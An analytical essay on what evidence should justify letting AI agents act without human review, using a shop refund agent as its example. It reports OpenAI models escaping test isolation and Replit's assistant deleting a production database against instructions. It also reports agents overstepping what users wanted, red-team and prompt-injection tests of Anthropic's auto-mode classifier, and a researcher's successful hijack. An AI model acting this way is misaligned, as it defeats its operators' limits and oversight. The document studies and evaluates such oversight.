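# Evidence standards for letting AI systems act without supervision, whatever the model's size

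## What does it mean to let an AI system act without supervision?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions such as sending a message, deleting a file or paying out money. Most current agents run on large language models, which by themselves only produce text. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide whether a person reviews each action before it takes effect. If nobody does, the action is unsupervised. Someone may still read the log later or switch the agent off when complaints arrive, but by then the message has been sent or the money has left the account.

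An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $50, about 1,000 of them a day. At first, a clerk approves every refund. The owner wants to drop that step and asks what evidence would justify doing so. The owner first has to be clear about what permission to act without approval would cover, and the vocabulary for this is unsettled.

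### Agents, harnesses and grants of autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "agent". It quotes OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and cites Anthropic, which defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so a system that asks permission at every step would barely qualify, which is awkward when the question is whether the system ought to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more plainly as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition leaves the amount of supervision open, so the shop has an agent both before and after the clerk stops checking.

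The harness is the software between the model and the shop's payment system, and it supplies the model with tools, memory, permissions and checks. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes a short description from the documentation of Anthropic's coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, two of which restrict what the agent does. The sandbox sets which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. The permission model sorts the actions within reach into those the agent may take automatically, those that need a person's approval, and those that are off limits. Gertler and colleagues separate the two because each can fail without the other. For example, an agent that never leaves its sandbox can still destroy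 something inside it that nobody authorised it to touch.

The same model can behave quite differently in two harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is one task against six, and the comparison did not control for computing effort, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They also report that OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and that the company then built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, that tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran in the production harness, with its production instructions, instead of the research set-up. This figure comes from one developer and one evaluation, but it is still hard to attribute either result to the model alone.

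A grant of autonomy is permission for a specific agent to take a specific class of action in a specific setting without prior review. An agent here means a particular model in a particular harness, and an action class is a group of actions with similar consequences, such as reading files, issuing refunds or deleting records. For example, a shop owner might allow an agent to issue refunds of up to $50 on orders in the shop's own database. That grant would not let the agent change a customer's delivery address, and an agent built on another model would need its own grant.

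### Ability, permission and intervention

An agent may be able to do things it isn't permitted to do. Suppose the shop's payment tool accepts refunds of any amount, and the $50 limit appears only in the agent's instructions. The agent can then send $5,000, although nobody permitted it. Gertler and colleagues class such instructions as guidance, which the model receives and may or may not follow; a mandatory check must not depend on the model's discretion. If the shop writes the limit into the payment tool's code, the agent can no longer send the $5,000 refund.

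Anthropic measured how often people step in when using Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the default settings still asked users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, but an interruption doesn't replace prior review, because the earlier actions in that turn have already taken effect. A low rate of intervention also doesn't show that an agent rarely errs, because the rate can be just as low when nobody is paying attention.

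The same data suggest that better models are not the only reason people hand over more work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly across model releases, but if autonomy depended on ability alone, it should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic concludes that users' trust, their ambitions and the product itself probably all contributed. The user population was also growing and changing over those months, so the figures cannot separate these causes.

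### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the SAE levels of driving automation as a scale that both regulators and industry can use. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are based on the role left to the user. That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement.

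| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | What the user reviews beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Each action, by asking for it or approving it |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time | The shared plan, and whatever the user chooses to inspect |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The plan and the agent's questions |
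| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action marked for approval | Only the marked actions and the obstacles |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and use an emergency off-switch | Nothing |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, in which the model, tools and computer stay the same and only the user's role changes. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and summarises what the user opens. At level 5, the agent finds the literature, downloads data, runs the analysis and delivers a finished report. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a much weaker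 one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the range of actions the agent can take. An agent that runs unwatched in the background, with a calculator as its only tool, has a good deal of autonomy but very little agency.

The claim accurately describes what developers can choose, but it doesn't show that every choice is equally well justified. That depends partly on the agent's capability, which also affects the result of the test that Feng and colleagues themselves propose. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more help from a user in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate, and assigns a level according to the help it needed. An agent that succeeds alone on all the main tasks counts as level 5. Its developer could still ship it with an approval step on every action, so the test measures how much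 help an agent needs, which is not quite the same as how much autonomy its designer gave it. Anthropic takes a somewhat different view of the role of design, in which autonomy emerges from the model's behaviour, the user's oversight habits and the product's design together, and no single party sets it. The view that autonomy is a design choice fits the refund agent fairly well, because the shop owner controls the approval step directly.

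Some actions go ahead without prior review well before level 5. A level 2 agent already works on its own tasks while the user is busy with others. At level 3 the user sees a plan and answers questions, but many individual steps go ahead unseen. At level 4 the agent pauses only for actions on a list or for obstacles it cannot get past, such as a missing password. For example, an agent that asks a clerk about every refund above $50 and pays the rest by itself is at level 4. It has a human approver, but the refunds it pays by itself are unsupervised. A level describes the agent as a whole, as would the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues suggest outside bodies could issue, but the owner is deciding whether to allow one class of action without supervision.

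Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. In a shop, the customer makes the request, and a customer's approval of their own refund is not a check, so the reviewer who matters is a person acting for the shop. A second AI model could approve each payment, which might be useful, but the payment would still take effect before any person had reviewed it.

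### What "model size" measures

People often judge how far to trust a model by its size, meaning its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A dense model uses all its parameters to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it has both a total and an active parameter count. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model that has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion, using 16 of its 896 experts per token. The 26-billion-parameter model in Google's *Gemma 4* family activates 3.8 billion. The Kimi model is about 108 times as large as the Gemma model by total parameters and about 27 times as large by active parameters. The total count mostly determines how much memory a model needs, and the active count mostly determines how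 much computation each token takes.

Even the number of active parameters depends on what is counted. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion active parameters for a model with 31.7 billion in total, or 3.75 billion when the count includes the input embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

Training compute is a separate measure: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A common approximation for language models is

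training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, and so does training one with 100 billion on 1 trillion tokens. A compute threshold would therefore treat the two models alike, even though one is ten times the size of the other.

Price is a poor guide to any of this. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Mistral lists it at $2.10 per million output tokens. Kimi K3 is 2.8 times as large but costs about seven times as much, at $15 per million output tokens according to SemiAnalysis.

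Size and capability also diverge, though less completely. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The two may not be comparable on other benchmarks. The chapter's chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, shows an OLMo 3 model in last place with 78.1%, while the others all exceed 91%.

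Outsiders cannot compare many of the most capable models by size. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement, published in July 2026, ranked the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but a performance ranking does not show which of the three is largest. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware a developer used or from the model's architecture and data. Where neither is possible, it infers compute from benchmark scores, but these estimates cannot be used to test whether compute predicts performance, because they are based on performance. Without published parameter counts, a rule that only models above some number of parameters may act alone would be impossible to check for many of the models that people would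 most expect to pass.

### The refund agent with two different models

Suppose the shop builds its agent twice. The first version runs on Gemma 4 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model that Google's *Bringing Gemma 4 12B to your laptop* presents as suited to agent work and everyday tool use on an ordinary machine. The model needs at least 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Android Authority's *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (2026). At two bytes per parameter it would fill 24 gigabytes, so a 16-gigabyte laptop would have to run a compressed copy, and the owner would need evidence about that copy specifically. In its *FunctionGemma* announcement, Google offers an even smaller model, with only 270 million parameters, as a "fully independent agent" for private, offline tasks.

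The second version uses a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, which the shop accesses over the internet. The model's developer does not publish its parameter count.

Everything else stays the same. Both versions can look up an order, read the shop's refund policy and call a payment tool whose code rejects anything above $50. Larger claims go to the clerk. Both keep a log and handle the same 1,000 or so refunds a day, some for mistaken or dishonest claims. If every refund were wrong and for the full $50, the shop would lose $50,000 in a day. If the clerk needs a minute to check each one, a day's refunds take nearly 17 hours to check, whichever model is running.

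Both versions would also have the same permission to issue refunds of up to $50 on the shop's own orders without a person checking first. The owner may feel more comfortable giving it to the frontier model, and may be right to, but that feeling is not yet evidence of how well it handles refunds. What would someone have to show about the laptop version and the frontier version before the shop stops checking each refund?

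## What should decide how strict the standard is?

The shop owner could ask for a week of clean results from the refund agent, or for a year of them and an outside audit. How much evidence to ask for could depend on the model, judged by its parameter count or training compute. It could depend on the field of use, so that an agent in a hospital would face stricter rules than one in a shop. Or it could depend on how much harm the action would do if the agent got it wrong.

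AI law mostly bases the strictness of its standards on field of use and training compute. Engineers in older safety fields base it on the consequences of failure, which is the better approach for deciding when an agent may act alone. Training compute is more useful for deciding which models to examine for dangerous capabilities.

### How engineers grade by consequence

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the sensor, controller and valve that shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own permitted range of failure. The range covers the chance of failing when needed for equipment that acts only in rare emergencies, and dangerous failures per hour for equipment in constant use.

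| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The engineer calculates the required reliability from how often the operator can accept the harm. Suppose that without protection the reactor would burst about once in 10 years, and that the operator can accept at most one burst in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail in no more than 1 emergency in 500, a probability of 0.002, which falls in SIL 2. If the same reactor stood beside a school, the operator might accept only one burst in 50,000 years. The permitted probability would drop to 0.0002, which falls in SIL 3. The calculation doesn't use the number of lines of code, so the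 requirement would rise even if the software were exactly the same.

Aviation has a similar scheme. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. (They also give the SIL 4 limit as less than 10⁻⁵, which is stricter than the standard's own band.) Regulators derived the aviation figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

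Less serious failures have looser limits. A failure that could kill or badly injure a few passengers may happen at most once per 10 million hours, and one that mainly adds to the crew's workload at most once per 100,000. The companion standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels by the worst failure they could contribute to. The top level has 71 objectives for planning, review and testing, and the bottom level has none. A short program that moves the flight controls belongs at the top level, while a very long one that plays films to passengers can be at the bottom. A longer program costs more to verify, but its length doesn't change which standard applies.

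The grading carries over to AI agents better than the numbers do. DO-178C does not set a failure probability for software. Its objectives concern how engineers wrote and checked the program, and nobody can trace a language model's behaviour to written requirements line by line. The numbers in IEC 61508 would be far too strict for a shop. SIL 1 in constant use allows one dangerous failure in roughly 11 to 114 years. At 1,000 refunds a day, that would mean at most one wrong refund in about 4 million, which the clerk surely doesn't achieve. IEC 61508 is also about harm to people and the environment, so a mistaken $50 refund would not need a SIL.

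*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cross-field framework for AI agents, modelled on the graded certification used in aviation and car safety. The paper surveys power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks, and finds the same gaps in all four, including weak human oversight and no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness. It also argues that trustworthiness depends on both the model and what a wrong action would do in a particular setting.

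### Field of use in the EU's AI Act

According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the EU regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. For systems, risk depends largely on the field of use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses including exam scoring, sorting job applicants' CVs, credit scoring, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. A CV-sorting tool is on the list whether it runs on a laptop model or a frontier model. Retail refunds are not on the list, so the Act would probably not treat either version of the shop's agent as high-risk.

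The field an AI system is used in is a fairly good guide to how serious its mistakes could be, but it can overstate or understate the risk. A hospital's agent might only draft appointment letters, while a shop's agent might be able to delete every customer's order history. The Act partly allows for this by letting a system in a listed field avoid the high-risk label if it only performs a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

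The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the rules for AI inside regulated products depend more on the consequences of failure. Under the amended Article 6, a component used solely for convenience, automation or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

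Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

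The Act does not generally require people to approve each action beforehand. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though it exempts some law enforcement, migration and border uses. Other high-risk systems could in principle act unsupervised, as long as somebody can watch and intervene in a way that suits the risk. A stop button might be enough for an agent that works slowly through a long queue, but it would do little about a single deletion that takes a second.

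Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the article's wording but postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it may limit Article 14 and other requirements for regulated products whose own safety law protects people at least as well.

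Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly just gave more time. A rule based on field of use is open to this complaint because it can impose many duties on a fairly harmless task in a sensitive field. Grading each action by the damage it could do would partly answer the complaint, but it would be harder to administer, because a regulator can tell that a tool sorts CVs much more easily than it can estimate that damage.

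### Compute thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The AI Act bases the strictness of its rules for general-purpose models on training compute. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria that include its number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users. These duties have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not defer them.

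A model with 100 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, by the approximation given earlier. A dense model with 12 billion parameters, the size of the one on the shop's laptop, would need about 139 trillion tokens.

Two American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to closely follow California's law, uses the same two thresholds but allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. It takes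 effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 addresses unsupervised action in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the definition doesn't cover a few thousand dollars of mistaken refunds.

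All three laws put these duties on the company that develops the model. None of them forbids a shop from letting a model above the threshold issue refunds, and being below the threshold doesn't mean a model is safe to leave unsupervised.

### What compute thresholds are good for

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody can test the model's capabilities until training is at least partly done. Outsiders can also check compute against hardware and spending. Compute is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, since a developer can't easily train a leading model with little compute just to stay under a threshold. Because few companies can afford the largest runs, a high threshold exempts nearly everyone else.

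Compute thresholds also cover dangers that a list of uses would miss. A general-purpose model that can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network can do so whether its developer sells it for office work or for homework. Regulators therefore need a way to choose which models to examine for such capabilities, and new ones have tended to appear first in large training runs. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend compute as a first filter. They advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs, and whether to let a model act without review is a decision about safeguards.

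The main objection to any fixed threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer resources. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at about $0.0004 a question. Costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, by about 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter two years later.

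The 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean that the model became 13 times smaller or took 13 times less compute to train, because price also depends on chips, competition and the seller's profit margin. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a slower fall in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year. When they used only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and allowed for cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

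The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance matters more for a compute threshold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that this compute has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about 27 months. A model just over California's threshold today would be matched in early 2029 by one just under the EU's. The capability may reach consumer hardware even sooner. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier on several measures of performance.

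Supporters of thresholds have a reasonable answer. The purpose is to catch a dangerous capability when it first appears, and by the time cheaper models have it, regulators and defenders have had a year or two to prepare. The AI Act also lets the Commission adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. That works for a warning system, but the shop owner needs to know how a particular agent handles refunds, and the training run's position relative to 10²⁵ says very little about that. (The measured effect of model size on reliability is a separate matter, and a mixed one.)

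### Grading four actions

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) argues in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that the requirements should attach to the action. According to the paper, human institutions have long governed doctors, judges and financial officers without monitoring how they think. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a separate authority. The paper proposes the same for AI agents, which could plan freely but could not carry out a high-risk action until they had the required confirmations.

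The proposal leaves each organisation to decide which actions are high-risk. The organisation can't skip this decision, because collecting several confirmations for every action would, as Salfeld-Nebgen concedes, be too burdensome for routine work. It can consider how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect and how quickly someone would notice. The table applies these criteria to four actions. The grades are judgements and could differ in another setting.

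| Action | Severity of an error | Can anyone undo it? | People affected | How soon someone notices | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Trivial while unsent | Yes, by deleting the draft | The user | At once, on reading it | Minimal |
| Refunding $50 | Up to $50 | Sometimes, if the customer cooperates | The shop and one customer | Days or weeks, when the accounts don't match | Low |
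| Renewing a prescription | Possibly serious injury or death | The drug can be stopped, but harm may be permanent | One patient | Days or weeks, unless a pharmacist catches it | High |
| Deleting a production database | Possibly the end of the business | Only from a working backup | Every customer and employee | Minutes | High; very high without a tested backup |

Sending the email would get its own grade, since a wrong message to the whole customer list is neither trivial nor reversible. A single wrong refund does little harm, but an agent repeats its mistakes. If 1% of the day's 1,000 refunds are wrong and each is for $50, the shop loses $500 a day, or about $15,000 if nobody looks at the accounts for a month. If customers discover a phrase that always gets a refund, the error rate will rise. The owner should therefore grade the refund by how much the agent could lose before someone notices.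 A daily check of the accounts would reduce that amount a good deal.

Renewing a prescription gets a high grade even though each error affects only one patient and most renewals are routine. The patient might have developed a kidney problem since the last prescription or started another drug that interacts with this one, and someone may notice too late to help.

Detecting a database deletion quickly makes almost no difference, because the data is already gone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit, whose AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. People presumably noticed quickly, but only a backup or some other way of restoring the data could help. If somebody has tested a backup by restoring data from it, the deletion can move down a grade without any change to the model.

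The owner shouldn't just average the columns, because a good score in one can hide a serious danger in another. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score illustrates the problem. It gives violations of low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and multiplies the average weight by how often violations occur. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks therefore gets the same score as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. If the first pays out mistaken refunds and the second deletes databases, the owner shouldn't treat them alike. Rabanser and colleagues do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging hides rare catastrophes. Aviation's scale is much steeper, with a limit 100 times stricter at each of the steps described above. The owner should probably use a steep scale for agents too, judging severity and reversibility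 first and then using the other two columns to adjust the result.

The grade for refunds is the same for the laptop version of the agent and the frontier version. But a more capable model may be able to do things outside its assigned action, which adds to what could go wrong. OpenAI's models, for example, broke out of their test environment, which a small model would be less likely to do. If the frontier version could get around the payment tool and into the order database, the owner would have to consider the consequences of that too. The owner can do this by grading everything the agent could plausibly reach, which may well be more for the frontier model. Its training compute would at most be a reason to look more carefully.

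### Should some agents never act alone?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, then at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that no amount of evidence should justify the highest level of autonomy. They rank agents by how much control passes from people to the system. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use, and then plans several steps in a row. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Each higher level brings some benefit but also adds risks to safety, privacy and security, because errors can build on one another with nobody in a position to catch them. They conclude that the benefits of the highest level don't justify its risks, and they favour agents that leave people some control.

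One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing the report with other warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible, catastrophic decisions, but a weaker one for keeping them in charge of refunds, where a mistake costs $50 and the shop can correct its procedures the next day.

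The paper's position is more compatible with grading by consequence than its title suggests. The refund agent has a fixed set of tools, so it ranks below the top of the paper's scale. An agent that can write and run any code has no fixed set of actions, so its owner can't list what it might do or grade the consequences. The safe assumption is then the worst case, which for most organisations would rule out unsupervised action. An effective sandbox would change this by limiting what the code can reach, so a ban on every agent that writes its own code seems too broad, and a ban on unsupervised agents whose reach nobody can establish is easier to defend.

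Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of approvals. Its study of how people use agents argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer approvals, but the argument is plausible for low-grade actions. A clerk who needs nearly 17 hours to check one day's refunds properly will start to skim, and the shop will then be paying for a check that catches little. The argument is much weaker for a prescription or a database deletion. These are rarer in most settings, so a reviewer can spend longer on each, and catching a single error can justify many checks. Even then, requiring approval is only worthwhile if the reviewer would notice the mistake.

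## How good is the human review that autonomy replaces?

The shop owner can compare the unsupervised agent with the existing safeguard, the clerk. Under a comparative standard, unsupervised action is acceptable if it is at least as safe as the review it replaces. If the clerk lets through 40 of every 100 wrong refunds, an automatic check that lets through 20 is an improvement, even though 20 is still a lot. The standard is attractive because it compares the agent with a real reviewer rather than a perfect one.

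To apply it, the owner needs the miss rate and the false-block rate of both the clerk and whatever replaces the clerk. The miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a reviewer lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that a reviewer stops. Both rates are necessary because a clerk who rejects every refund has a miss rate of zero. Few organisations have measured either rate for their human reviewers. Anthropic measured a human miss rate in 2026 and used it to justify removing most approval prompts from its coding agent.

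### Anthropic's decision

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative to Claude Code's approval prompts as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, serves as a runtime gate, a check outside the acting model that can allow, block or escalate an action before it takes effect. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

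Less than five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan.

The main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier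 blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have caught very few additional commands in this experiment.

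Anthropic attributes the testers' poor result to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, yet they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work.

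The 97% is weaker evidence than the experiment. Most prompts are for safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them too. The 39% is also hard to interpret, because someone might reject a plan after reading it carefully or simply because they would have designed the program differently. The fall from 17% to 5% is more direct evidence of fatigue, since the testers in both cases were reviewing commands they should have refused.

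### Problems with the comparison

Anthropic ran the study and sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own code. Developers might read a prompt more carefully if their own database were at risk, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful too. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that real users are fairly lax. At some point, 62% had either skipped permission checks altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so the classifier replaces no human review in those sessions.

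Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still leaves the other 11%. The August results also don't include a false-block rate, so it is unclear how much legitimate work the classifier would have stopped in the same sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, gave both false-block and miss rates. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and missed nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

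Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity.

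These sessions weren't randomly assigned to manual or auto mode. People may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, and those sessions would then contain more harm however well the users reviewed. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would no longer have an advantage.

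Two outside organisations tested the classifier, though neither compared it with people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

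Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. It ran 72 scenarios 10 times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with the automated review in OpenAI's coding agent. But they succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. Auto mode's classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

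Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result, but some contrary evidence has since appeared. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that security researcher Rehberger tried three versions of an attack five times each and succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts. Rehberger called the rates representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive.

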